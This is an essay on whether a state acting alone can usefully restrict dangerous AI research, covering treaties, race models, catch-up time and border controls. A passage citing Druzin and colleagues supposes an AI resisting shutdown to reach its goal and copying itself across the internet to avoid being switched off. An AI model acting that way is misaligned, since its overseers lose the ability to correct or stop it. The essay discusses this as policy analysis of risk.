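# Unilateral security measures against AI research, and the design of treaties to restrict it

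## What it means to restrict AI research, alone or by treaty

A government that fears dangerous research on artificial intelligence (AI) can restrict it alone or with other governments. It takes a unilateral measure when it acts without a matching commitment from any other state. For example, it might ban the research at home, make its laboratories contain their work, police its borders, or try to keep other states from doing the research. Under a treaty, several states accept common limits. Advocates of a treaty usually argue that unilateral measures fail because research that stops in one country continues in another, and the damage from it can reach everyone. Lawyers developed this argument for human cloning around 2002 and had extended it to AI by 2013.

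Most concern today is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks.

### Compute, algorithms and data

A modern AI system consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. To train the system, a developer runs it on a huge number of examples. After each batch, a program measures how far the output was from the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. How well the system performs depends on data, compute and algorithms. The data includes text, code, images and often practice problems whose answers a program can check. Compute means the chips and the computing work they do, which engineers count in single arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The algorithms are the design of the system and the procedure for training it.

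As a rule of thumb, training the systems behind chatbots takes about six operations (FLOP) per weight for every token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. A system with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running that many operations takes thousands of specialised chips several weeks, in a building with a conspicuous electricity supply, so large training runs are the obvious thing for a government to limit.

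A limit on training runs alone becomes less effective over time, though, because of algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose a state forbids runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and methods double in efficiency every year. Three years later, a developer can legally build what would have taken 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the law came into force. To preserve the limit's original effect, the state has to keep lowering it or restrict research on algorithms as well. That research is much harder to detect than a large training run, because testing a new method may take only a few researchers and a modest amount of compute. Once the method leaks or is published, anyone with chips can use it.

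### Dangers that cross borders

A release occurs when an AI system or the files needed to run it get beyond the developer's control through accident, theft or publication. A release is hard to reverse or to contain within one country, because a finished system's weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and running the system takes far less hardware than training it did.

An accident can cross a border without any release, if a system misbehaves while running a power grid or payment network that neighbouring countries share. Loss of control is worse, since the people responsible can no longer correct the system. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, describe several ways this might happen. A system might resist shutdown because it can't reach its goal once it is switched off. It might spread copies of itself over the internet, so that it couldn't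 be shut down from one place. Or infrastructure and finance might depend on it so heavily that turning it off would be too disruptive. They argue that nobody can rule out these possibilities, but acknowledge that a runaway cycle of self-improvement might hit diminishing returns and stop.

Misuse crosses borders because the developer, the attacker and the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack or weapon can be in three different countries. Druzin and his co-authors contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which take rare expertise to make and whose manufacture outsiders can monitor. AI is code, and someone who has the code needs only enough computing power to run it.

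The danger of military surprise, in which a rival gains a decisive advantage from AI before others can respond, pushes policy in the opposite direction from the other dangers. The R Street Institute (2023) observed that some analysts and policymakers chiefly fear the United States falling behind other nations, especially China, while others fear losing control of AI systems. The first group has a reason to speed up research at home, and the second to slow it down everywhere. For a state with both fears, a ban may reduce the risk of losing control while increasing the risk of falling behind.

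### Ineffective, insufficient, self-defeating

Someone who claims that unilateral restrictions "don't work" could mean several things. Take a state that puts its own risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent if it does nothing and would tolerate 1 per cent. (The figures are invented.)

A measure that leaves the risk at 10 per cent is *ineffective*. For example, the state might outlaw large training runs, but the only company affected might rent the same number of chips across the border and finish on schedule.

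A measure that brings the risk down to 7 per cent is *insufficient*. For example, a state might make its own laboratories secure their weights against theft, while the weights at foreign laboratories remain as easy to steal as before.

A measure that raises the risk to 12 per cent is *self-defeating*, because it was meant to make the state safer but leaves it less safe than if the state had not acted. This could happen if the law stops a careful developer that is in the lead, and a foreign developer then overtakes it and builds the same system with fewer precautions.

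An insufficient measure may well be worth the money and effort it takes, and a state can add other measures to it, but a self-defeating measure is a mistake even if it takes neither. To show that a measure is insufficient, a critic only has to point to the danger that remains. To show that it is self-defeating, the critic must establish that the measure itself changes what happens abroad or strips the state of some protection, and that the resulting harm outweighs whatever the measure achieved at home. Advocates of treaties don't always distinguish these claims.

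### From human cloning to AI

*Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), by the health law and bioethics scholars Annas, Andrews and Isasi, contains a draft "Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species". Its parties would outlaw any attempt to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with one carrying deliberate genetic changes that later generations would inherit. The proposal starts from a strong version of the precautionary principle, the rule that states may or must act against a serious danger before science is certain of it. In this version, the person proposing a risky activity has to prove that it is more likely to help than to harm. Annas, Andrews and Isasi thought the only way to shift the burden of proof like this was to outlaw the activity, so that its supporters would have to get the law changed before they began. Each nation can pass such a law by itself, but they argued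 that only an internationally enforceable ban can be effective, because scientists and laboratories can move.

*Arbitrage, Bioethics, and Cloning* (Isasi and Annas, 2003) describes a real case in which Jamie Grifo, an American infertility specialist, sponsored an experiment in China because he could not legally or ethically carry it out in the United States. The team moved the nuclei of early embryos into donated eggs and transferred five of the resulting embryos to a patient. Three fetuses developed, but none survived. Isasi and Annas call this practice regulatory arbitrage. The American restriction did not prevent this particular experiment.

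Their article also contains the best evidence against overstating the point. China outlawed the procedure soon after the publicity. Woo Suk Hwang, a South Korean cloning researcher, threatened to take his work to Singapore, China or Britain if his government prohibited it, but two weeks later he suspended the work and promised not to transfer the technology abroad without permission. No country had offered itself as a haven for cloning babies. Isasi and Annas conceded that, with so much condemnation and so few likely customers, the world might end up with a ban in practice and no convention. The United Nations talks that France and Germany had initiated in 2001 stalled in December 2003 over whether to ban cloning embryos for research too, and in 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration instead of a convention.

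The relocation argument depends on a willing host country and enough demand to make the move worthwhile. AI research looks harder to restrict on both counts, since governments compete to attract AI laboratories and commercial demand is enormous. The same incentives also tempt countries to leave a treaty. Annas and colleagues mention in a footnote an objection by Gregory Stock, an advocate of genetic enhancement, that nobody could enforce such a treaty because any country stands to make money by selling what the others have banned.

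In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013), the lawyer Grant Wilson proposed a single treaty for bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, partly because he expected the three fields to merge. He considered only bioengineering an immediate threat and thought the danger from AI lay in the future. He also outlined institutions for the treaty, including an expert body with regulatory powers.

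Wilson gives four reasons why the treaty must be global, and they support different conclusions about unilateral measures. First, researchers could make a national ban ineffective by moving to unregulated states. The physicist Richard Seed, for example, threatened to clone a human in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it. Second, if only some states hold back, "rogue states" could gain a monopoly over the dangerous technology, which would make restraint self-defeating. Third, competing countries might sacrifice safeguards for speed. Fourth, a state might refuse to regulate for fear of putting its industry at a disadvantage, which explains why unilateral measures are rare but not what effect they would have. The evidence for these points is thin. Seed's threat came to nothing, and Wilson draws the monopoly argument from a writer on nanotechnology. Wilson identifies mechanisms that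 could operate, but how strongly they operate in AI is an empirical question.

### What international law already requires

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so other states may lawfully go on doing what the parties have given up. Customary law, by contrast, binds every state except those that objected persistently while the rule was forming. It grows out of what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. Treaty rules can also become custom. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) gives the example of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, whose ban on using chemical and biological weapons in war now applies to every state, party or not.

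The customary rule closest to the AI problem is the duty to prevent cross-border harm. In its classic case, fumes from a smelter in British Columbia damaged land in Washington State, and the arbitrators held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury of this kind in another state. Later decisions turned this into a duty of due diligence. A state that knows, or ought to know, of a risk of significant harm across its border must take reasonable steps against it, such as regulating and supervising the activity, assessing its effects beforehand, and warning and consulting the states at risk. A state that has taken reasonable steps has not broken the rule, even if the harm occurs. Applied to AI, the duty would plausibly require safety rules and supervision of laboratories, but it is unlikely to forbid the research. Even this application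 is an extrapolation, since the case law is mostly about pollution and other environmental damage.

Wilson found the treaties no better. AI and nanotechnology were "essentially unregulated", so he examined bioengineering, where some law did exist, and found holes in every instrument:

- The Convention on Biological Diversity obliges parties to control the risks of modified organisms but names no specific laboratory precautions and has no means of enforcement.
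- The Cartagena Protocol, which elaborates on that convention, deals mainly with trade. If a modified virus escapes towards a neighbour, the state must notify the neighbour, and it decides largely for itself which risks are acceptable.
- The Biological Weapons Convention exempts work with a peaceful purpose, which covers most research that could go wrong by accident, and it has no system for checking compliance.

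The United States stood outside the first two. (In a popular version of the argument, Wilson (2012), in *Emerging Technologies*, puts it outside all three, which is a slip: it ratified the weapons convention in 1975.)

Critics sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, on the ground that it might destroy the Earth. An American appeals court dismissed the case because the plaintiff had shown no "credible threat of harm". Wilson concluded that courts are badly equipped to handle dangers that are improbable but enormous. Anyone asking a judge to halt an AI project would probably face the same difficulty.

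International law on AI has changed only a little since. In a survey written around 2019, Rhodes and Kemp still found no direct international law on the development of high-level machine intelligence. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI convention for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and largely exempts research on systems not yet in use. Some people in the industry have called for something stronger. In 2023, three founders of OpenAI proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, and the UN Secretary-General supported the idea (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

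In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, published in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal obligation to regulate AI. They start from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. They argue that this principle has spread from the environment to public health and hazardous technology, that its original purpose was to protect human life, and that the alarm among AI experts is enough to trigger it. In response to those who want proof first, they quote small island states in the climate talks of the 1990s, which said, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Treating precaution as a general principle of international law, they combine it with the human right to life and conclude that states have a positive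 duty to act against the risk of extinction.

The argument is weakest where it moves from precaution as a principle to precaution as a legal duty. Its own footnotes record that a World Trade Organization panel in 2006 knew of no authoritative ruling that made precaution a rule of general or customary law, and that one scholar confines the principle to the environment. The most helpful authority is an International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea opinion saying that states "must apply the precautionary approach", but it concerned marine pollution under an existing treaty. Wilson had also seen that wording like Rio's removes an excuse for inaction without requiring any action, so he wanted states to write an affirmative, binding version into a new treaty.

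Druzin and his co-authors quote Cass Sunstein's objection that the precautionary principle can forbid both regulation and inaction, because both carry risks. The objection is strong here. If banning research at home might give the lead to a more reckless developer abroad, the principle counts against the ban as well as for it. A state with a duty to "regulate AI" therefore still has to work out what its own ban would do.

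## What happens when one state bans or slows the research alone

If a government outlaws the most dangerous AI research while every other state remains free to continue, the work may move abroad and the home industry may fall behind. Foreign developers may sacrifice safety for speed, and the least careful of them may end up as the only ones with the technology. Wilson gave all four risks as reasons for a global treaty. But a ban could cause any of these problems without making the state less safe than before.

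### Work and business move abroad

Richard Seed could easily threaten to clone a human in Mexico or Japan because a cloning laboratory is small. An AI laboratory is only partly portable. Its researchers can fly abroad and its model weights fit on a few hard drives, but its data centres stay behind. Replacing them abroad takes chips, electricity and lengthy construction. Renting foreign data centres is quicker, if enough exist.

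In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour expect American companies that can no longer build at home to build in countries such as the United Arab Emirates or China. They write for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. They cite a *New Yorker* report that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, suggested in the company's early days that it could play world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. OpenAI never held such an auction, so Brockman's suggestion, like Seed's threat, shows that the idea occurs to people but not how many would act on it.

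A government can make relocation harder by forbidding its companies and citizens to do the research anywhere, much as American law forbids American companies to bribe officials abroad. To continue the research, a company would then have to give up its home market as well as its buildings. Individual researchers are harder to stop from leaving. Leahy and Alfour report that several employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have returned to China to join or found companies there, even though no ban had given them a reason to leave.

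When one state bans the research, where the work moves matters more than whether it moves. If the work continues abroad at the same speed and with the same precautions, the ban is ineffective but harmless. The ban is self-defeating if the new host country supervises laboratories less strictly, or if its government would seize the results and use them against the state that drove the laboratory out.

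Research can also shift within a country to whatever the law doesn't cover. Leahy and Alfour expect a ban on new data centres to push companies towards better algorithms. They quote an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that the language model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to train originally, while an equivalent costs about $73 today, more than 500 times less. The comparison overstates their case a little, because the cheaper version repeats something that people already know how to do. It doesn't show that a company could build a new frontier system on a fixed stock of chips.

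Wilson expected states to fear for their home industry, and they are probably right to. Lost sales would make a state poorer, but they would threaten its security only if it needs the industry for its defence, or if the cost becomes so unpopular that a later government drops the ban. A law that stops companies from training more capable systems but lets them keep selling the ones they have would postpone much of the economic damage.

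### Rivals trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That team's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

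A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own level of safety. The calculation is short when nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. By lowering s by a small amount ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. On the other hand, it had a chance of 1/n of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

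s = μ / (e × n).

Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they are more numerous or more hostile to one another. They also take fewer when μ is small, which means that skill matters little compared with cutting corners.

If all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, up to a maximum of 1. A team that is far ahead can afford to be careful, while one that is barely ahead can't. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case in which each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

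| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Information makes the race more dangerous, which surprised the authors. A team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close, has a reason to gamble that an ignorant team lacks. (The percentages only illustrate the formulas. Nobody has measured μ or e for real laboratories.)

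Armstrong and his colleagues did not put a one-sided ban into their model, but adding one is easy, and the result counts against the view that the race makes unilateral restraint self-defeating. Suppose two teams have e = 1, public capabilities and a gap of 0.2 between them. In the race, the leader chooses s = 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the leader's government requires complete safety, the runner-up can win with any s below 0.8. Because it also wants to avoid a disaster, it chooses a value just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster drops to about 20 per cent. If the government closes its team down, the other team has no rival and takes every precaution.

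The government has given up victory. With e = 1 it minds defeat as much as disaster, so it has a strong reason not to impose the rule, even though the rule makes an accident less likely. Slowing the team without making it more careful raises the risk instead. If the government limits the team's computing power and so cuts its lead from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader responds by lowering s to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 80 to 90 per cent.

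In this model, restraint reduces the danger of an accident if it stops the leader or makes it safer, and increases that danger if it only narrows the leader's lead. Every team in the model is also equally averse to disaster. If a rival would be reckless even with nobody chasing it, a complete halt by the leader could be dangerous too, but because of the rival's own attitude to risk rather than because of racing.

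Armstrong's best-scoring team always wins. In real research, a weaker team may be lucky. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore let two states compete with some chance for the laggard. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55 per cent chance of winning. At m = 10, the same lead gives it 88 per cent. As m grows without limit, the result approaches Armstrong's model.

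Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because states have little reason to sacrifice safety if doing so barely improves their odds. Decisiveness also changes how information affects risk. States that learn they are close in the race cut corners on safety, while those that learn they are far apart feel less pressure to do so. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, publishing capabilities makes the race safer than keeping them private when decisiveness, m, is below about 6, and more dangerous when it is above.

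In the missile race of the 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles, hoping that the United States would give up. Instead, the Americans believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961, when they discovered the mistake, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa's secret nuclear programme, by contrast, set off no race, since its rivals didn't know how far behind they were. A few cases selected to illustrate a model can't test it, but the missile race is relevant to AI bans because the Americans were driven by the belief that their rival was ahead. A state that halts its research relieves that pressure on its rivals only if they can see that it has halted.

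Acting alone looks worse in two extensions of the model. In the first, Emery-Xu and his colleagues assume that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do, and they find that a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. The second covers races in which the loser's work is also dangerous, for example because every test carries some risk. Each state then spends less on safety, because it pays for all of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival. A state that withdraws from such a race is still exposed to the risk from its rival's tests.

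*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an economic model of competing firms, includes a case in which the risk of disaster is high relative to profits and each firm wants to stop if its rivals do, but not otherwise. If governments have similar preferences, that would explain why none of them goes first, but it wouldn't mean that going first makes a disaster more likely.

### How long a leader can stop

People who fear that "rogue states" will gain a monopoly assume that these states can build the technology without the careful states' help, and that they would use it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races between states, describes conditions under which they might not use it. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard refrains from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A leader that stops makes catching up easier,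 so the effect of stopping depends heavily on how long the laggard takes to catch up.

A pause by the United States alone "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper is by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the development of superintelligence. The paper cites data from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems, but does not derive the figure.

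Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works with twelve months. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures capability on a scale from 0, a system that automates the engineering of AI, to 1, a system that surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader is at F on this scale and a follower is further back, at F_B. The follower advances at the speed

dF_B/dt = a_B · exp(γt) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · (F − F_B).

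The part before the plus sign is the follower's own research. It speeds up as the follower acquires more compute, represented by exp(γt), and as its AI systems get better at helping with research, represented by φ. The rest is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader to the follower. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap, so it contributes less as the gap narrows and nothing once the follower catches up.

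In a simplified example, the follower is 6 units behind the leader and moves at 1 unit a month, of which 0.2 comes from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. If the leader stops, diffusion slows as the gap closes, because the follower has less left to learn from the leader. When the gap has halved, diffusion has dropped to 0.4 and the follower's speed to 0.6. The follower takes about twelve months to catch up, rather than the six it would take at constant speed.

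With constant own research a and an initial gap G₀, the general formula is

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀/a.

The ratio u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. In the example, u = 0.8/0.2 = 4. The larger u is, the more the catch-up time exceeds the original lead.

The twelve-month catch-up time is an assumption, not a finding. Gan took it and the six-month lag from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated that for the two to be compatible, diffusion must supply 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. In the simplified version of the model, the same catch-up time would require 94 per cent with a four-month lag and 58 per cent with an eight-month lag.

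The disagreement between six and twelve months is therefore about diffusion, since both figures start from a lead of roughly half a year. Anyone who takes that lead as the length of the pause is in effect assuming that the follower doesn't slow down when the leader stops. If Gan removes diffusion and gives the follower enough research capacity to keep pace, the catch-up time is 6.0 months. If the follower also has as much compute as the leader, it is 4.4 months.

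Some American progress certainly spreads to China. Leahy and Alfour say that Chinese developers have used public access to American systems to distil them, which means training their own systems on the answers, and have produced versions "nearly as strong". But this doesn't show what share of Chinese progress would disappear if American progress stopped, and the length of the pause depends on that.

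Once the follower passes a halted leader, it has nobody to learn from and must rely on its own research. In Gan's calibration, that research runs at about 13 per cent of the speed the leader would reach at the same capability and date. If the leader stopped for good at 0 on the scale, Gan's parameters imply that the follower would draw level after 12 months but need roughly another 36 to reach the top. The leader would have got there in 18 months at full speed, so a permanent ban would delay the most capable systems by about two and a half years. A follower that relied less on diffusion would be much quicker.

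Scher and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own estimate, because nobody knows how long it would take to get from the present frontier to superintelligence. They also apply the catch-up argument to treaties. They expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would reach the frontier in a couple of years.

A leader that slows down instead of stopping can stay ahead indefinitely, provided it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. If the leader advances at speed v and the follower's own research at speed a, the gap settles towards (v − a)/δ, which is positive whenever v is greater than a. In Gan's calibration, the leader could cut the share of its compute devoted to making systems more capable from 50 per cent to about 0.86 per cent without being overtaken. The figure is so low because cutting compute to a quarter only halves the speed.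 However, the lead would shrink to almost nothing, leaving the leader no time to react if the follower did something alarming. At a share of 0.5 per cent, with more compute going to safety research, the follower overtakes after about 20 months.

### Rules that make the leader safer and the world less safe

Gan also assigns each country's programme a risk of catastrophe, meaning a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The risk comes partly from using powerful systems and partly from training more powerful ones, and safety research reduces both. If the leader develops AI at full speed with no foreign rival, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If a follower races behind it, the chance that one of the two causes a catastrophe is 80 per cent.

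He then lets the leader's government impose various rules while the follower carries on at full speed:

- Under a monthly risk ceiling, companies slow down whenever the danger would exceed a set level, and they use the freed compute for safety research.
- Under a model lag, companies may use only AI systems of a certain age to help with their research.
- Under fixed shares, companies devote 5 per cent of their compute to capability research and 25 per cent to safety research throughout.
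- Under a pause, they stop capability research for twelve months and use the compute either for safety research or to serve customers.

The results depend heavily on what happens when the first country reaches the top of the scale. In his main version, Gan assumes that both programmes then stop being dangerous, for instance because that country can use its AI to intervene against the other. In the alternative version, each programme remains dangerous until it reaches the top itself.

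| Leader's rule | Global risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Part caused by the follower (percentage points) | Global risk if both programmes run to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13 | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47 | 99% |
| Model lag | 87% | 36 | 97% |
| Pause, compute to customers | 71% | 18 | 96% |
| Fixed shares | 41% | 31 | 86% |
| Pause, compute to safety research | 29% | 10 | 94% |

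If one ignores the follower, the ceiling cuts the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 per cent, and the lag cuts it to 68. With the follower included, both measures raise the global risk above that of an unrestricted race. They slow the leader late, when its systems are already powerful, which gives the follower time to catch up. Two countries then have very dangerous systems instead of one.

This is the clearest example so far of a unilateral measure that defeats itself, but it depends on the assumption that whoever finishes first makes everybody safe. Delay near the finish then does harm because it postpones that safety. Without that assumption, the ceiling leaves the global risk at 99 per cent and the lag lowers it slightly, to 97, so both measures are nearly useless but do no harm.

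The other rules do better because of when they cause delay and what companies do with the spare compute. Fixed shares spread the delay over the whole period instead of concentrating it at the end, and the pause puts it at the beginning, while systems are weaker. Pausing for a year and using the compute for safety research reduces the risk to 29 per cent, whereas using it to serve customers leaves the risk at 71 per cent. A government might be tempted to limit the harm to its industry by letting companies sell more of their existing services, but in this model that would remove most of the benefit.

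Gan says the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of national capabilities or of the risk. The 75 per cent, the 18 months, the lag and the catch-up time all come from the AI Futures Project's example. If going from 0 to 1 takes 36 months instead, a race carries a global risk of 87 per cent, and the best pause reduces it only to 49 per cent.

A larger omission is that Gan's follower keeps to a set course whatever the leader does. It doesn't relax when the leader slows down, cut more corners when it gets close, or pause when the leader pauses. Armstrong and Emery-Xu studied the first two reactions. The calculation therefore shows a way that a sensible-looking domestic rule could backfire, which a regulator ought to check for, but it doesn't show how likely this is with a real rival.

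### What a state can gain by acting alone

A pause is useful only if somebody uses the time. The leader in Gan's analysis gets most of its benefit from a year of safety research before the dangerous systems arrive, which continues to protect it afterwards. Anyone who expects little from a year of safety research should also expect little from a lone pause, even if the rival takes the full twelve months to catch up.

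A state can also gain more time, without anyone's consent, by slowing the spread of AI knowledge. Leahy and Alfour write that American companies pass on what they know by publishing key methods, giving the public access to their best systems, guarding their data centres poorly and losing staff to foreign competitors. A government could limit several of these without banning any research.

In Gan's scenario, halving the rate of diffusion extends the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. If the leader lengthens its pause to match, the global risk falls from 29 to 18 per cent. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, which is the sort of effect that governments seek from export controls on chips, extends the catch-up time to 13.5 months and brings the risk down to 24 per cent. (These figures again assume that the first arrival ends the danger, and Gan leaves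 out what the measures would cost.)

Too much secrecy can do harm, however, because knowledge about safety spreads by some of the same routes. When Gan tested this in the version where both programmes run to the end, a lone pause with safety research left a global risk of 94 per cent, which fell to 47 per cent if the follower adopted half of the leader's progress on safety. A leader that expects others to catch up therefore has good reason to keep its methods for making systems more capable secret and share its methods for making them safe, although this is difficult because the same research may do both.

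Acting alone may also persuade others to act. In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of the American stockpile and restricted further research to defence, without requiring the Soviet Union to do the same. Britain had proposed a treaty that summer, and the American decision made one much easier to negotiate. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972.

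In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea, and eliminate those launched from the ground. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures in response eight days later. The two sides took thousands of warheads out of service without negotiating a treaty.

Both cases show that other states sometimes follow a state that moves first, but that their response can be unreliable. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its programme. The reductions of 1991 were not inspected, so neither government could be sure that the other had done everything it promised.

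The weapons' owners could also spare them. American officials doubted the military value of biological weapons for a country with a nuclear arsenal, and many of the short-range warheads had lost their purpose when the Cold War ended in Europe. A state that leads in AI would be giving up something it values highly and its rivals want. This would make the gesture more convincing, but governments would be less likely to attempt it, and a rival might prefer to take the lead. The leader can limit its risk by setting an end date for the pause and offering to extend it if others join. It then risks losing only part of its lead, as long as it has correctly estimated how long rivals would need to catch up.

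Much also depends on what the state gives up. Leahy and Alfour want a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, but they oppose a ban on new data centres in the United States alone. They argue that superintelligence would be uncontrollable and would endanger the government of whichever country built it, so any country does well to forbid it even if no other does. But its precursors, such as chips and today's AI systems, have military, scientific and economic uses. Leahy and Alfour call giving these up without a matching commitment "unilateral disarmament", and see no reason why China would follow the example.

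It is hard to accept both of Leahy and Alfour's objections to the data-centre ban in full. They argue that the ban wouldn't stop American companies from reaching superintelligence, because better algorithms and existing data centres would be enough, and that it would seriously weaken the country. But if companies can easily do without new data centres, the ban would do the United States little harm, and if they can't, it would slow the work that Leahy and Alfour most want to prevent. Both objections hold only if the ban hurts the economy and the armed forces but delays superintelligence too briefly to matter.

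That may well be true, but it would mean the country loses more than it gains from the ban. It doesn't show that the ban would bring superintelligence closer. For the precursors to superintelligence, Leahy and Alfour recommend agreements whose obligations begin only when enough countries have joined, so that no government has to restrain itself first and hope others follow. They think a national ban on superintelligence itself needs no such condition, but they acknowledge that it would leave developers in other countries free to build it.

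## Why containment and border controls do not stop a release abroad

If developers in other countries carry on with the research, a government can still try to protect its own territory from what they build. Containment keeps a country's own AI systems in. Laboratories guard the weights against theft, for example, or test systems on computers with no connection to the internet. Border control keeps foreign systems out by blocking files, websites and network traffic from abroad. (Controls on chips leaving a country do neither, since they aim to stop foreigners from building the system at all.)

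### What containment at home leaves untouched

How much a country can achieve by containment depends on its share of the world's laboratories. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten laboratories are working on a dangerous system and that each has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting it escape. The chance of at least one escape in a year is then 9.6 per cent. A country with one of the ten could reduce this to 8.6 per cent by making its containment perfect, and a country with five could reduce it to 4.9 per cent. A country with none can't change it, because it has nothing to contain. Containment is therefore insufficient even for the few countries that have frontier laboratories.

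Biologists have the same problem. In 2011, scientists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread easily among ferrets, and critics feared that it might escape. A strict safety code in one country would not protect it against an escape in another. Wilson records that in 2006 and 2011 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention called on one another to make their laboratories safer, but neither call was binding, and dozens of states were outside the convention.

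### Routes across a border

Publication is the simplest route. Some developers put their models' weights on the internet for anyone to download. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. The weights also fit on a pocket-sized drive, so a government determined to keep them out would have to search luggage as well as network traffic.

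Theft has the same result, against the developer's wishes. In February 2023, Meta let approved researchers download a language model called LLaMA, and within about a week someone had posted the files for anyone to copy. Someone with access leaked those files, but a criminal or an intelligence service could do the same by breaking in. Countries harmed by a stolen system may have had no dealings with the laboratory and no way to make it more careful.

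With a remote service, the weights stay in a data centre abroad and only the user's questions and the system's answers cross the border. A government can tell internet providers to block the service, or tell the company not to serve the country's citizens.

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. It can act on computers in one country while its weights stay in another, and its requests may look much like those of any other visitor. Blocking a foreign AI service does not protect a country from such an agent, because the block only stops the country's own people from using the service, and the agent can do harm there even if none of them ever have.

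### How much a leaky barrier achieves

Sometimes a single success is enough, as when one copy of a model gets in and people duplicate it. If each attempt has a probability p of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of getting through a barrier, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. With 300 attempts it is 95 per cent. A barrier ten times better, which lets through one attempt in a thousand, reduces the chance to 10 per cent for 100 attempts, but with 1,000 attempts it is 63 per cent again.

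Treating the attempts as independent is a strong assumption. If they all exploit the same flaw and the defender has already repaired it, a hundred attempts may be no better than one. But an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance next time. AI agents could raise or lower the chance of success, because copies of the same system can pass on what they find but probably also share weaknesses.

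In other cases the volume of crossings matters, and the source is growing. Suppose that something abroad doubles every three days and a barrier stops 99 per cent of the crossings. For as many to arrive as would have arrived without the barrier, the source has to grow a hundredfold. That takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, doublings, so the barrier delays arrival by about 20 days. In general,

delay = T × log₂(1 / (1 − b)),

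where T is the doubling time and b is the share of crossings that the barrier stops. A barrier that stops 90 per cent buys 10 days, and one that stops 99.9 per cent buys 30. Each tenfold improvement adds the same ten days, although it probably costs much more than the last one.

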